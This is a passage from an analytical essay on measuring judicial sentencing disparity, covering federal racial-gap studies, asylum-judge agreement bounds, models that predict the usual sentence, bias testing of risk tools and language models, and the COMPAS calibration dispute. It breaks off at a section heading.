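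Also adjusting for the final offense level reduces the estimated racial disparity from 3.0 months to 1.6. Cohen and Yang prefer the larger estimate because the offense level itself varied with the judge, so adjusting for it leaves out any disparity that arises when the level is set. Relative to other defendants, Black defendants received offense levels 0.18 higher before Republican appointees, perhaps because of how judges settled disputed facts or how lawyers bargained over them.

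It is less clear that the judges were responding to race. The difference came largely from serious drug and violent crimes. If Republican appointees punish those crimes more heavily, and Black defendants in the sample face more of the gravest charges, these judges' sentences will show a wider racial gap even if they ignore race. Another weakness is that Cohen and Yang could match only about half of all federal cases to a judge, partly because they had to use the sentence itself to find the match. Sentences averaged 59 months in the matched cases and 47 months in the full data. Within the matched cases, however, the two groups of judges sentenced defendants with very similar recorded traits.

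In the first few years after *Booker*, the difference between the two groups of judges grew to 4.7 months because Democratic appointees reduced their racial gap. Republican appointees did not increase theirs. Disparity between judges can therefore grow when some judges start treating racial groups more equally.

The appointing party is a crude way to sort judges. Rhodes, Kling and colleagues (2015), in *Federal Sentencing Disparity*, a working paper for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, let the racial gap vary from judge to judge. Their model gives each judge two effects, one for White defendants and one for Black defendants. Subtracting the first from the second shows how far that judge's racial gap is from the average one. Across judges, the spread of these differences follows from

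variance of the difference = σ_W² + σ_B² − 2 × ρ × σ_W × σ_B

where σ_W and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two effects and ρ is the correlation between them.

They scaled each sentence by how much sentences vary within the same cell of the guideline table. They first analyzed 76,405 men sentenced by 1,292 judges between 2005 and 2012, in cases without drugs, weapons or a reduction for helping prosecutors. On that scale σ_W was 0.27, σ_B was 0.28 and the correlation was 0.81, so the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.17 for the racial gap. Judges who were harsh toward White defendants were usually harsh toward Black defendants too, and judges differed more in overall severity than in the size of their racial gap.

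Some of that severity comes from the local court rather than the judge. The main model adjusted only for the circuit, which usually covers several states, so a judge in a harsh local court looks like a harsh judge. When Rhodes and colleagues adjusted for the smaller districts instead, the spread of judge effects, averaged over their groups of cases, fell from 0.36 to 0.23 for White defendants and from 0.40 to 0.30 for Black defendants. A harsh local court affects both groups, so it probably also raises the correlation.

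Goldrosen, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Racial Disparities in Criminal Sentencing Vary Considerably across Federal Judges*, also found that racial gaps in sentence length vary considerably from judge to judge. They analyzed 380,000 federal sentences from 2006 to 2019. After adjusting for the district and the recorded facts of the case, White defendants' sentences were on average 13 percent shorter than Black defendants' and 19 percent shorter than Hispanic defendants'.

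### Disparity and agreement

Two judges can grant the same share of applications and still disagree about nearly every case. Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, make this point about US immigration courts, where judges decide whether to grant asylum to people who fear persecution at home. Suppose two judges would each grant five of the same ten applications, so the disparity between their grant rates is zero. They might choose the same five people and agree on every case, or choose the opposite five and never agree. If their choices were unrelated, they would agree about half the time.

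Agreement is the chance that two judges would give the same decision in the same case. Court records almost never show it directly, because only one judge decides each case. But the judges' grant rates do set limits. If one judge would grant a share p of the cases and the other a share q,

lowest possible agreement = |p + q − 1|

highest possible agreement = 1 − |p − q|

| First judge grants | Second judge grants | Lowest agreement | Agreement if choices are unrelated | Highest agreement |
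|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 82% | 100% |
| 9% | 81% | 10% | 25% | 28% |

Auerbach and Sobel were responding to "Refugee Roulette", a 2007 article by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag. It reported that grant rates ranged from 9 to 81 percent among 23 Los Angeles judges who had each decided at least 50 Chinese applicants' cases. In Miami, rates for Colombian applicants ranged from 5 to 88 percent. "Refugee Roulette" concluded that the most important moment in many cases is when a clerk assigns the judge.

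Auerbach and Sobel object that this infers disagreement from averages. They also doubt that the averages were comparable, because some judges may get more of certain cases, such as those involving minors, and not all judges served at the same time. The most extreme pair among 23 judges is also a poor guide to a typical pair. These are good objections to treating the whole system as a lottery. But if the two Los Angeles judges heard similar cases, the last row of the table applies to them, and they would have disagreed at least 72 percent of the time. Luck can't explain much of that, because over 50 cases it changes a judge's grant rate by only about 7 points.

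To compare judges more fairly, Auerbach and Sobel used applications filed between May 2007 and September 2014, before the applicants knew who their judge would be. They compared each judge with a randomly chosen colleague who was holding first hearings on the same day. They could do this for 92,218 cases in the 16 busiest courts. They used a model that adds up 200 small decision trees to estimate the chance that each of the two judges would grant asylum, based on the applicant's nationality, language and other recorded facts.

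They then calculated two measures of disparity. The first averages the differences between a judge and colleagues, so being stricter with some applicants can cancel out being more generous with others. The second uses only the size of each difference, which prevents this canceling. For most of the 20 busiest judges in New York, the first measure was around 4 percentage points and the second around 18, so a judge who looked ordinary on average could still treat particular kinds of applicants quite differently than colleagues did.

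To narrow the limits on agreement, they assumed that unrecorded evidence moves all judges in the same direction, so a detailed account of torture wouldn't make one judge more likely to grant asylum and another less likely. They also assumed that two judges who saw all the same evidence would decide independently. Under these assumptions, judges agree at least as often as they would if their decisions were independent given the recorded facts. How much more often depends on α, a number that can't be estimated from the data. If α is 0, unrecorded evidence adds nothing to agreement. If α is 1, it aligns judges' decisions as much as the recorded facts do.

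| Assumption | Average agreement in the 16 courts |
|---|---|
| Judges clash as much as their grant rates allow | 62.7% |
| Unrecorded evidence adds nothing (α = 0) | 73% |
| It matters as much as the recorded facts (α = 1) | 78.2% |
| It matters three times as much (α = 3) | 85.9% |
| Judges agree as much as their grant rates allow | 88.4% |

Auerbach and Sobel consider an α of 1 more than reasonable, because the records contain nothing about the merits of each person's claim. They compare the resulting 78.2 percent with the 75 percent agreement in a court where seven of eight judges would decide a case the same way. They conclude that the evidence doesn't justify condemning these judges as a group for being partial.

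That conclusion seems too reassuring, because even with 78.2 percent agreement, more than one applicant in five would get a different result from a second judge. Judges who rarely grant asylum will also agree in most cases almost automatically. In West Los Angeles, where the grant rate was 8.8 percent, two judges who each granted at that rate but never chose the same person would still agree 82 percent of the time. It would be more informative to know how often a second judge would also grant asylum to someone the first judge had accepted. Auerbach and Sobel define this measure, but their main results concern overall agreement.

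They also count every case that didn't end in a grant as "not granted", including the 60 percent that ended in neither a grant nor a denial, for example because the applicant withdrew. Keeping these cases is reasonable, since applicants may give up because of the judge they drew. But much of the agreement therefore concerns cases in which no judge ruled on the claim.

New York is the most informative court because it handled about a third of all the cases and granted 56 percent of them. Which judge heard a case still mattered a great deal to applicants there. With α at 0, agreement was about 60 percent, not far above the 51 percent expected if judges' decisions were unrelated at that grant rate. On the measure that ignores direction, six of the 20 busiest judges differed from their colleagues by more than 30 percentage points.

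In criminal sentencing, the same logic means that a judge effect is a minimum estimate of how much judges differ on the same case. If two judges' average sentences differ by 6 months, their sentences for the same case differ by at least 6 months on average, and possibly by much more. Suppose half the cases are drug crimes, where the first judge's sentences are 30 months longer than the second's, and half are frauds, where they are 18 months shorter. The judges' averages differ by only 6 months, but their sentences for the same case differ by 24 months on average.

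Measuring agreement about months also requires deciding how close is close enough, since 36 and 37 months are nearly the same sentence. Auerbach and Sobel suggest this for outcomes with a fixed range:

agreement = 1 − (average squared difference) / (largest possible difference)²

On a scale from 0 to 120 months, two judges whose sentences always differ by a year would score 0.99 for agreement. That makes a year in prison look trivial, so the average difference in months is probably the better number to report. Auerbach and Sobel leave limits on agreement for such outcomes to future work.

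### Giving many judges the same file

An experimenter can observe agreement directly by asking many judges to sentence the same defendant on paper. If 35 of 50 judges choose prison and 15 choose probation, the chance that two randomly chosen judges agree is

(35 × 34 + 15 × 14) / (50 × 49) = 57%

With sentence lengths, the experimenter can compare all 1,225 pairs of judges and report how many months apart their sentences typically are. Every judge has the same file, so the experimenter doesn't have to assume anything about unrecorded evidence.

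The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge's 1974 study of federal judges in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. As Anderson and colleagues recount, the organizers sent identical presentence reports to 50 judges and asked what sentence each would impose. In one case the harshest judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, while the most lenient chose 3 years. Sentences were spread throughout the range, so the disagreement wasn't due to a few eccentric judges. More experienced judges were no more consistent with their colleagues, and neither were judges who had taken part in sentencing councils, where a judge discusses a case with two others before deciding.

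In 1977 William Austin and Thomas Williams reported a similar experiment in which 47 district court judges sentenced five hypothetical cases. They also found wide differences in sentence length. Five cases can show that judges can disagree, but are too few to estimate how often they would disagree over a normal year's work. Experimenters also choose the cases, and borderline cases will produce much more disagreement than a typical docket.

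A paper case leaves out much of what a judge would normally see and hear. In the 1974 study, the judges received the files by mail over six weeks and sent back their answers. They never met the defendant, heard no arguments from lawyers and had no history of plea negotiations to consider. Some may have thought less carefully than they would have in a real case, and others may have given the answer they thought a good judge should give.

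Parole caused a more specific problem because the organizers didn't tell the judges whether to allow for early release. One judge might write down 12 years expecting the defendant to serve four, while another who also wanted the defendant to serve four years might write down four. Milton Heumann, who summarized a later reanalysis of the data, reported that much of the apparent disagreement came from different beliefs about how long the defendant would serve. An experiment with current federal cases would largely avoid this problem because Congress has since abolished federal parole.

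## Predicting the usual sentence and reading departures from it

Asking dozens of judges to sentence the same defendant on paper is practical for only a few cases. A usual-sentence model estimates the sentence other judges would have given in every case in a court's files.

### Building the model

The analyst first chooses the target, such as months in prison, and what "usual" means. Suppose four judges gave 12, 12, 12 and 60 months in similar cases. A model trained to minimize squared errors predicts the mean, 24 months, while one trained to minimize absolute errors predicts the median, 12. If a fifth judge gives 12 months in a similar case, that sentence is a year below the usual one when "usual" means the mean, but equal to it when "usual" means the median.

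The next choice is which inputs to give the model. Each input works as an adjustment, so the earlier arguments about charges and criminal records also apply here. An input must also have existed before the judge decided, because documents written afterwards can reveal the result. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, gives an example from the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. Its decisions introduce the losing side's arguments and the winning side's with slightly different stock phrases, so a model can "predict" the outcome from the wording. Zambrano suspects that such cues explain some published accuracies of 97 percent or more. A sentencing model with this flaw would reproduce nearly every sentence, leaving departures close to zero.

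The analyst then fits the model on other judges' cases. Suppose one judge hears half of a court's burglaries and gives 36 months where colleagues give 24. A model trained on all the cases predicts 30, so this judge appears only 6 months harsher than usual. Leaving out the judge's own cases lowers the prediction to 24 and shows the full 12-month difference.

The last steps are to predict each sentence, subtract the prediction from the sentence imposed, and rank the resulting departures. Ranking them by months alone would put mostly serious crimes at the top, because long sentences vary more. Dividing each departure by the typical prediction error for that kind of case gives a better ranking. If predictions are typically off by 4 months for burglary and 25 months for robbery, a burglary sentence 10 months above its prediction is unusual, but a robbery sentence 20 months above its prediction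 is ordinary.

### What a departure can contain

Suppose a defendant gets 34 months and the model predicts 24. The departure of 10 months could have five sources:

| Source | Example | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded facts | The victim was injured, but the records omit it | +7 |
| Judge severity | This judge is harsher than colleagues toward everyone | +3 |
| Group bias | This judge is harsher toward the defendant's group | +2 |
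| Chance | The judge would have given slightly more on another day | −1 |
| Model error | Other judges would have averaged 23 months, not 24 | −1 |

The analyst sees only the total departure from the predicted sentence, not how much each cause contributed. Averaging over many cases cancels out chance, and if the court assigns cases at random, differences between judges' average departures mostly reflect the judges. Differences between racial groups' average departures can still come from unrecorded facts or model error.

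A large departure in a single case is a reason to read the file, because the judge may have known something important that the model did not include.

### When the prediction contains the bias

A usual-sentence model can also miss bias completely. Suppose two large courts hear cases that are all alike and merit 24 months, with defendants split evenly between groups A and B. In the first court, every judge adds 6 months for group B. In the second, one judge in four adds 24 months for group B and the others add nothing. Group B averages 30 months in both courts.

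An analyst tests two models in each court. One uses facts that can indicate a defendant's group, such as the neighborhood, and the other excludes them.

| Court | Can the model infer the group? | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Departures for A | Departures for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every judge adds 6 | Yes | 24 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Every judge adds 6 | No | 27 | 27 | −3 | +3 |
| One judge in four adds 24 | Yes | 24 | 30 | 0 | +18 for the biased judges, −6 for the others |
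| One judge in four adds 24 | No | 27 | 27 | −3 | +21 for the biased judges, −3 for the others |

In the first row every departure is zero because the model has learned the extra 6 months as part of the usual sentence for group B, so the departures don't show the bias.

In the second row, the average departures differ by 6 months, which is exactly the size of the bias. Only that difference is meaningful, because Group A's sentences appear to be 3 months too short even though they are what the cases merit.

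In the third row the biased judges stand out, even though the model can infer the group. But the unbiased judges look 6 months too lenient, because their colleagues have raised the average. (The court has only four judges, so leaving out each judge's own cases would change the figures to +24 and −8.) Such a model is therefore much better at finding a bias that a few judges have than one they all share.

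A model that cannot infer the group can make unbiased sentencing look biased, because the facts that reveal the group may also be good reasons for a longer sentence. Suppose no judge is biased, but group B's defendants have longer criminal records, for which every judge properly adds 6 months. If the analyst removes criminal record from the model because it is correlated with group, the model again predicts 27 months for everyone, and the departures are again −3 and +3. This is omitted-variable bias, and an analyst can't distinguish it from discrimination using the departures alone.

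### Trying to take shared bias out

*Identifying biases in legal data* (Sargent and Weber, 2021) dealt with shared bias by building a second model to compare with the first. The data came from the prosecutor's office in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Sargent and Weber studied two decisions that come before the sentence: whether the court released the defendant without upfront payment, and whether a case settled by plea bargain ended with a less serious charge than it began with. For each decision they had about 35,000 drug cases and more than 12,000 theft cases.

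The first model, which Sargent and Weber call the "typical" judge, predicts past decisions from seven facts, including the charge, the defendant's age and the arresting agency. It leaves out race and sex, but they point out that this does little good when other facts reveal them. The second model, the "fair" judge, uses the same inputs but must also satisfy a fairness rule. One such rule, demographic parity, requires the model to predict the favorable decision equally often for each group. For release in theft cases, this rule cut the gap between groups in one type of model from 10.3 percentage points to 0.4.

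The size of that drop doesn't measure the court's bias. Under demographic parity, every difference between groups counts as unfair, even where their cases differ. A yes-or-no prediction can also exaggerate a gap. If judges release 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of another, a model given only each defendant's group will predict release for everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

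Another of their rules, equalized odds, compares the predictions with what judges decided. The model must predict release at the same rate for each group among defendants whom judges released, and also among those they did not. But the judges' decisions may themselves be biased. Suppose that, in identical cases, a court releases 60 percent of White defendants and 50 percent of Black defendants. A model that copies every decision satisfies the rule, because its predictions are always right for both groups, but it reproduces the whole disparity.

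Sargent and Weber also found that balancing favorable and unfavorable decisions in the training data usually narrowed the gaps. They took this as evidence that the large number of Black men in the data contributes to the bias, but the result doesn't support that conclusion because they didn't balance the groups. They also didn't evaluate how accurately either model predicted decisions, so it is unclear how well the models represent a typical judge. As they acknowledge, both models describe average behavior and would miss a few unfair judges in a mostly fair court.

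Bell, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *The Recon Approach*, start from individual cases instead. They designed their method for California's parole board, which decides whether to release prisoners who have served long enough to be eligible. The board holds about 6,000 hearings a year, and most transcripts are 100–150 pages long. The governor's office reviews every decision to release a prisoner but only a small fraction of the denials, so a denial inconsistent with similar cases can easily go unnoticed.

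The approach has two parts. In "reconnaissance", software extracts about 50 facts from each transcript, and analysts use them to learn what influences the board. In "reconsideration", a program compares each decision with the most similar past cases and flags it if it differs from most of them. Suppose the board releases 90 percent of prisoners who have served over 25 years, completed more than 15 rehabilitation programs and had no disciplinary write-up in five years. The program would flag the other 10 percent for a person to review. A denial does not become final for 120 days, which leaves time for this review.

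Bell and colleagues obtained 35,105 parole hearing transcripts, but their early prototype used 426 that researchers had coded by hand. The flagging tool was not yet complete. In *Project recon*, Hong (2023) later used machine learning to analyze the hearings and described the result as the most comprehensive picture of any parole system so far.

Bell and colleagues warn against using the flagging tool alone. If the board denies parole to Black prisoners more often, a denial will look more normal for a Black prisoner, so the tool will flag fewer of those denials. The problem can get worse if the tool learns from which flagged decisions the board reverses. With fewer Black prisoners' cases flagged, the tool will have fewer reversals to learn from and will flag even fewer of their cases.

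One remedy they suggest is to include race in the model and then check whether the predicted decision would change if the prisoner were not Black. In the first invented court, this method predicts 24 months for everyone and gives every group B defendant a departure of +6 months. The model can still include criminal record, which avoids the problem with removing it. However, the method misses bias in the recorded facts, for example if guards write up Black prisoners more often for the same behavior.

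Even a good flagging tool will send reviewers many ordinary cases. Suppose 20 of 1,000 defendants received an unjustified extra year and the tool flags all 20. If it also flags one in ten of the other 980, reviewers will get 118 files, and only 17 percent of those will involve an unjustified extra year.

### How well models predict sentence length

The number of false alarms depends on how accurate the predictions are, and sentence length is hard to predict. Much of the research uses Chinese criminal judgments, which are available in very large numbers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, trained a language model to look up statutes, local sentencing guidelines, legal books and past judgments while it works through a case. Its predicted prison term counts as correct if it falls in the right band out of ten, such as six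 to nine months.

| Method | Correct band, first dataset | Correct band, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with legal sources | 46.2% | 44.3% |
| Older classifier based on word frequencies | 42.1% | 33.2% |
| Much larger language model, no special training | 38.1% | 37.3% |

The new system was the most accurate in their comparison, which did not include the leading commercial models of 2026. It was still wrong more than half the time, even though the researchers had left out some harder cases, such as those with several charges. In Zambrano's review of earlier studies, accuracy ranges from 38 to 65 percent for predicting sentences in different selections from the first database, compared with 85 to 98 percent for predicting the charge.

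Sentences are harder to predict than charges partly because the relevant rules are scattered across national and local law. Chen and colleagues describe a man in Hunan province who cheated someone out of 50,000 yuan. National law sets three to ten years for fraud involving a "huge" amount, and Hunan's rules count 50,000 yuan as huge. The man confessed, repaid the victim and was forgiven, so he got the minimum of three years. An earlier system missed the local threshold and suggested one to two years. An analyst who compared the sentence with that suggestion would have found the judge at least a year too harsh, even though the sentence followed the rules.

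The other reason is discretion. Judges have to assess matters such as intent and remorse, and two careful readers of the same file can disagree about them.

How often a model predicts the correct band is also a poor guide to whether it is good enough to detect departures. A prediction one month off can land in the wrong band, while a prediction of 11 years for a 20-year sentence counts as correct because both are "over 10 years". The typical error in months, reported separately for each kind of crime, would be more useful.

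Greater accuracy doesn't make a model fairer either. In the first invented court, the model that can infer the group predicts every sentence exactly, while the other is always off by 3 months. An analyst who chose the more accurate model would choose the one that hides the bias.

The economist Daniel Chen (2018) makes a similar argument in *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, using influences that should not affect a decision. In his New Orleans data, sentences were 8 percent longer when the judge's and defendant's first initials matched. In US asylum cases where the applicant had no lawyer, judges were 3.7 percentage points more likely to grant asylum the day after a football win than after a loss. If these patterns are real, adding initials and football results to a model will improve its predictions, but a court should not want a recommendation based on them.

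### A separate model for each judge

A single model of the whole court averages over its judges. Some researchers instead train one model per judge or region and give every model the same case file, which imitates an experiment where many judges sentence the same defendant.

Zambrano describes a 2021 study by Wang and colleagues that did this with Chinese criminal sentences. They trained a "virtual judge" on each province's cases, gave every virtual judge the same test cases and measured how far apart the predicted sentences were on average. The provinces differed significantly. To check the measure, they had changed the sentences in one set of cases by known amounts and confirmed that the measure rose with the size of the changes.

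That check shows that the measure can detect inconsistency when the cases are identical. Real provinces hear different cases, and those cases are not randomly assigned between provinces to even out the differences. If thefts in one province are more serious in ways the records omit, that province's virtual judge will look harsher.

Zambrano applied the idea to individual judges, using 18,937 French appeal rulings on whether children should live with their mother, their father or both after their parents separate. Zambrano trained a specialist model for each of 13 judges, and a general model on the pooled rulings of judges with fewer than 300 decisions each, then tested whether each specialist predicted its judge's other rulings better than the general model did. The specialist predicted better for all 13 judges with one type of model, and for nine of them with two other types.

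Zambrano concludes that judges have stable individual patterns. The results suggest this, but the tests were small, with 62 to 165 rulings per judge, and some rulings concern siblings in the same case. For one judge, five of the 12 specialists trained on other judges did better than the judge's own specialist, even with the type of model that had done better in all 13 comparisons. That would be surprising if each specialist had captured a distinctive personal style. The general model was also trained on different judges, often from different courts, so part of the specialists' advantage may come from differences in the local mix of cases.

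### Does predictability mean that a judge is indifferent?

Chen proposes using the accuracy of predictions as evidence about judges. If a model can predict a decision before the hearing, perhaps the judge isn't paying attention to the facts of the case. Chen tested this on about half a million US asylum decisions:

| Information in the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Judge | 71% |
| Judge and nationality | 76% |
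| Judge, nationality and date the case opened | 78% |
| Everything recorded by the end of the case | 82% |

Judges granted asylum in about 35 percent of cases, so always predicting a denial would be right 65 percent of the time. Knowing the judge adds 6 percentage points to that accuracy, and everything recorded after the case opens adds only 4. Chen suggests that some judges may be making snap or predetermined judgments.

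Part of this has innocent explanations. War in an applicant's home country can be a good reason to grant asylum, and a judge knows about it from the start. The records may also omit what applicants said at the hearing, so even the full model can't show whether judges listened. And the share of correct predictions can stay the same when a judge does respond to evidence. Suppose a judge grants asylum to 40 percent of applicants with strong testimony and 5 percent of those with weak testimony. The best prediction is a denial for both groups, so information about the testimony wouldn't make the predictions more accurate, even though the testimony makes a large difference to applicants' chances.

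Chen found that judges who granted asylum very often or very rarely were the most predictable. This is partly arithmetic, since always guessing "denied" is right 95 percent of the time for a judge who grants 5 percent of cases but only half the time for one who grants 50 percent. Chen also found that judges with middling grant rates held more hearing sessions than those who rarely granted asylum. This is more informative because it suggests that the less predictable judges were not just deciding at random.

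Chen also makes the opposite argument in *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law*, that low predictive accuracy may be a sign of indifference, because a judge with no strong view of a case is more easily swayed by irrelevant things such as the time of day. The two arguments are compatible, since one is about judges ignoring the evidence and the other is about judges having weak preferences between outcomes. But if both high and low accuracy can indicate indifference, an accuracy figure alone can't establish it. The analyst has to find out which facts improve the predictions and whether those facts should matter.

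### When a model of judges does better than the judges

Chen's *Using Machine Learning to Detect Human Rights Abuses* (2018) suggests a more direct test, comparing the results of judges' decisions with those of a model trained to predict them. If the judges do better, they are probably making good use of facts missing from the data. If the model does better, the judges are probably reacting to things that don't matter.

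Kleinberg and colleagues made this comparison for bail in a 2018 study, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize. Bail suits the test because the law required these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be rearrested. The model trained on the judges' own decisions reduced crime more than the judges did. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court.

A model that copies judges' decisions can do better than the judges, as a small example shows. Suppose judges see 100 low-risk defendants, 10 percent of whom would miss court if released, and 100 high-risk defendants, 50 percent of whom would. The judges release 80 of the first group and 40 of the second. A model trained on these decisions gives low-risk defendants a higher predicted chance of release. If the court instead releases the 120 people with the highest predicted chance, it will release all 100 low-risk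 defendants and 20 high-risk ones.

| Who chooses the 120 people to release | Number who miss court |
|---|---|
| Judges, choosing at random within each risk group | 8 + 20 = 28 |
| The model of the judges | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Judges who can pick out 40 "high-risk" people with a true risk of only 10% | 8 + 4 = 12 |

The model learns what the judges' decisions have in common and leaves out variation between similar cases. Leaving out that variation helps if it is noise, as in the first row, and hurts if it reflects useful knowledge, as in the last row. Kleinberg and colleagues' result is therefore evidence that the variation in these judges' decisions did more harm than good, which a difference between judges' averages cannot show.

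Other findings from the study fit this explanation. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from the whole range of risk, rather than just detaining the next most dangerous people. But judges also made systematic errors. They gave too much weight to the current charge, often releasing high-risk people accused of minor crimes and treating low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. A model that copies judges will also copy that mistake. In simulations, a separate model that predicted misconduct directly could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent or detention by up to 41.9 percent.

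The result describes judges on average, and some judges may use unrecorded facts well. Rambachan reanalyzed the same data and estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct, though more may have done so.

Sentencing has no outcome comparable to a missed court date that would show which decision was better. Replacing each judge's sentence with the model's prediction would stop similar cases from getting different sentences depending on the judge or the day. Where only a few judges are biased, it would also spread the extra months they impose across the whole group they are biased against. In the first invented court, every group B defendant would still get 30 months.

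## Testing the recommendation itself for bias

If a model that predicts the usual sentence has learned to give one group six extra months, it will make those months look normal, so analysts have to test its recommendations for bias before using them to assess judges. In one respect, testing a model is easier than testing a person, because anyone with access to the model can run it on the same case many times and change any detail.

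### What an analyst can inspect

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. People accused of discrimination may lie about their reasons, and often don't know them. A judge who gave a Black defendant 30 months can't forget the hearing and sentence the same person again as if they were White.

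They distinguish two programs. The "screener" scores each new case, and the "trainer" builds the screener from past cases. Reading the screener's code won't generally reveal what it will do, so an analyst has to run it. But an analyst can examine three choices the designers made when they set up the trainer: the outcome to predict, the facts the screener could use, and the past cases to train it on.

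Knowing which outcome a tool predicts and which inputs it uses helps to trace a gap in its recommendations to its source. Suppose a tool recommends prison for 50 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of White defendants. An analyst retrains it to predict convictions for violent crime instead of any new arrest, and the gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 9. The analyst then removes past arrests that led to no conviction, and the gap shrinks to 5. The choice of outcome accounts for six points and the arrests for four. No one could run a similar experiment on a judge. The split can depend on the order of the changes, though, and it doesn't show which points are legally unjustified.

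Kleinberg and colleagues say their claim depends on developers storing every component of the algorithm, including the training data, and letting others examine and experiment with it. The law would have to require these records and regulate how people design algorithms. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. They repeated the point about legal changes a year later in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020).

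The most practical objection is secrecy, since courts already use tools that don't meet these conditions. The exact formula of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, is a trade secret, so outsiders can study its scores or build an imitation, but they can't retrain the original.

Another objection is that the training data may be biased. Kleinberg and colleagues accept this, and argue that the best remedy is sometimes to include race as an input to the algorithm. Their example is a college that uses teachers' letters to predict applicants' grades. If teachers write weaker letters for Black students, an algorithm given each applicant's race can learn that these students get better grades than their letters suggest, and adjust its predictions.

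Telling the algorithm a defendant's race helps it correct for bias only if it learns from an accurate outcome, which college grades might provide. In sentencing, the outcome is usually rearrest, which can carry the same policing bias as past arrests. Knowing the defendant's race won't help the algorithm correct for a bias that affects both past arrests and rearrest.

The last objection is that a judge still makes the final decision. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that records can show every case in which someone overrode the algorithm. The reasons for an override would be as hard to establish as those for any other human decision.

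### Changing only the race cue

The most direct test is to change one fact and run the model again. An analyst could take 500 presentence reports, make two copies of each that differ only in the defendant's stated race, and calculate

effect of the cue = average recommendation for the Black versions − average recommendation for the White versions

An ordinary risk model always returns the same number for the same inputs, so any difference comes from the cue. But if race is not an input, the difference will be zero whatever the model has learned from other facts. In the earlier charging example, a model that bases its recommendation on the charge would pass this test but still recommend sentences that are 7.2 months longer on average for Black defendants.

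To look for stand-ins for race, the analyst can change other facts correlated with it, such as neighborhood or past arrests, first separately and then together. The results show how much each fact affects the recommendation, but not whether the model should use it.

A model can also fail the test for a good reason. The college algorithm uses the applicant's race to correct for biased letters, so changing the race will change its prediction. Antidiscrimination law is often meant to prevent this kind of use, though Kleinberg and colleagues say the law isn't entirely clear in the college example.

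The test requires more care with language models. A name, a school or a street can suggest race, and changing a name may also change what it suggests about age or class. The output can also vary between runs. Suppose a model's recommendations for one file have a standard deviation of 6 months. With ten runs of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 6 × √(2/10) = 2.7 months, so a real gap of one month would usually go undetected. A thousand runs of each version reduce the standard error to 0.27 months. It is better to spread those runs over many files, because results from one burglary case may not hold for fraud cases.

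### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS became the best-known test case for bias in risk scores in 2016, when ProPublica reporters studied defendants from Broward County, Florida. They compared the defendants' COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10, with what happened over the next two years. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) summarizes the dispute that followed.

ProPublica compared COMPAS's error rates for Black and White defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it rated Black defendants as low risk about half as often as White defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

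Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that Black and White defendants whom the tool rated high risk reoffended at about the same rate. Other researchers found that COMPAS was also well calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended about equally often regardless of race.

Both sides had described the scores correctly. Here is an invented tool that sorts 100 people from each of two groups into high and low risk:

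| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 45 of 75 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 5 of 25 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| False-positive rate: non-reoffenders rated high risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| False-negative rate: reoffenders rated low risk | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

In both groups, 60 percent of people labeled high risk reoffend, as do 20 percent of those labeled low risk, so the tool is perfectly calibrated. But a larger share of group A reoffends, so the tool has to label more of that group high risk, including more people who won't reoffend.

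Chouldechova shows that this is unavoidable using an equation that holds for any tool with a cutoff:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

A tool's positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people it labels high-risk who reoffend, and a group's base rate is the share of the whole group that does. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false-positive and false-negative rates can't both be equal unless the high-risk label is never wrong. In the Broward County data, which covered 6,150 Black and White defendants, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for White defendants. At least one of the two error rates therefore had to differ by race at any cutoff where high-risk people of both races reoffended equally often.

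The imbalance can still affect sentences. Suppose a court gives everyone in the high-risk category 24 months and everyone in the low-risk category 12. Chouldechova proves that, among people who would not have reoffended, the gap in average sentence between groups equals the difference in sentence between the risk categories times the difference in the groups' false-positive rates. In the invented example, people in Group A who would not have reoffended serve an average of 12 × (0.60 − 0.33) = 3.2 months longer because more people in their group reoffend.

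Unequal error rates therefore help show who is harmed by a tool's mistakes, but they are weak evidence that the tool treats people with the same risk differently.

Calibration doesn't guarantee fairness either. Suppose a tool uses only the defendant's neighborhood, and within each neighborhood Black and White defendants reoffend equally often. Its scores will be calibrated by race even though it ignores a clean record or a steady job. If most low-risk Black defendants lived in neighborhoods with high reoffending rates, someone could use such a tool to raise their scores deliberately.

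Both tests also use the recorded outcome without checking it, so an analyst has to examine that outcome separately. Northpointe's guide, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote in a 2026 article, defines the outcome for its recidivism scale as any new misdemeanor or felony within two years. A tool that predicts this outcome can be calibrated and still give a judge little information about the risk of violence, because it counts a new theft and a new armed robbery as the same event.

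### Is the cost of fairness overstated?

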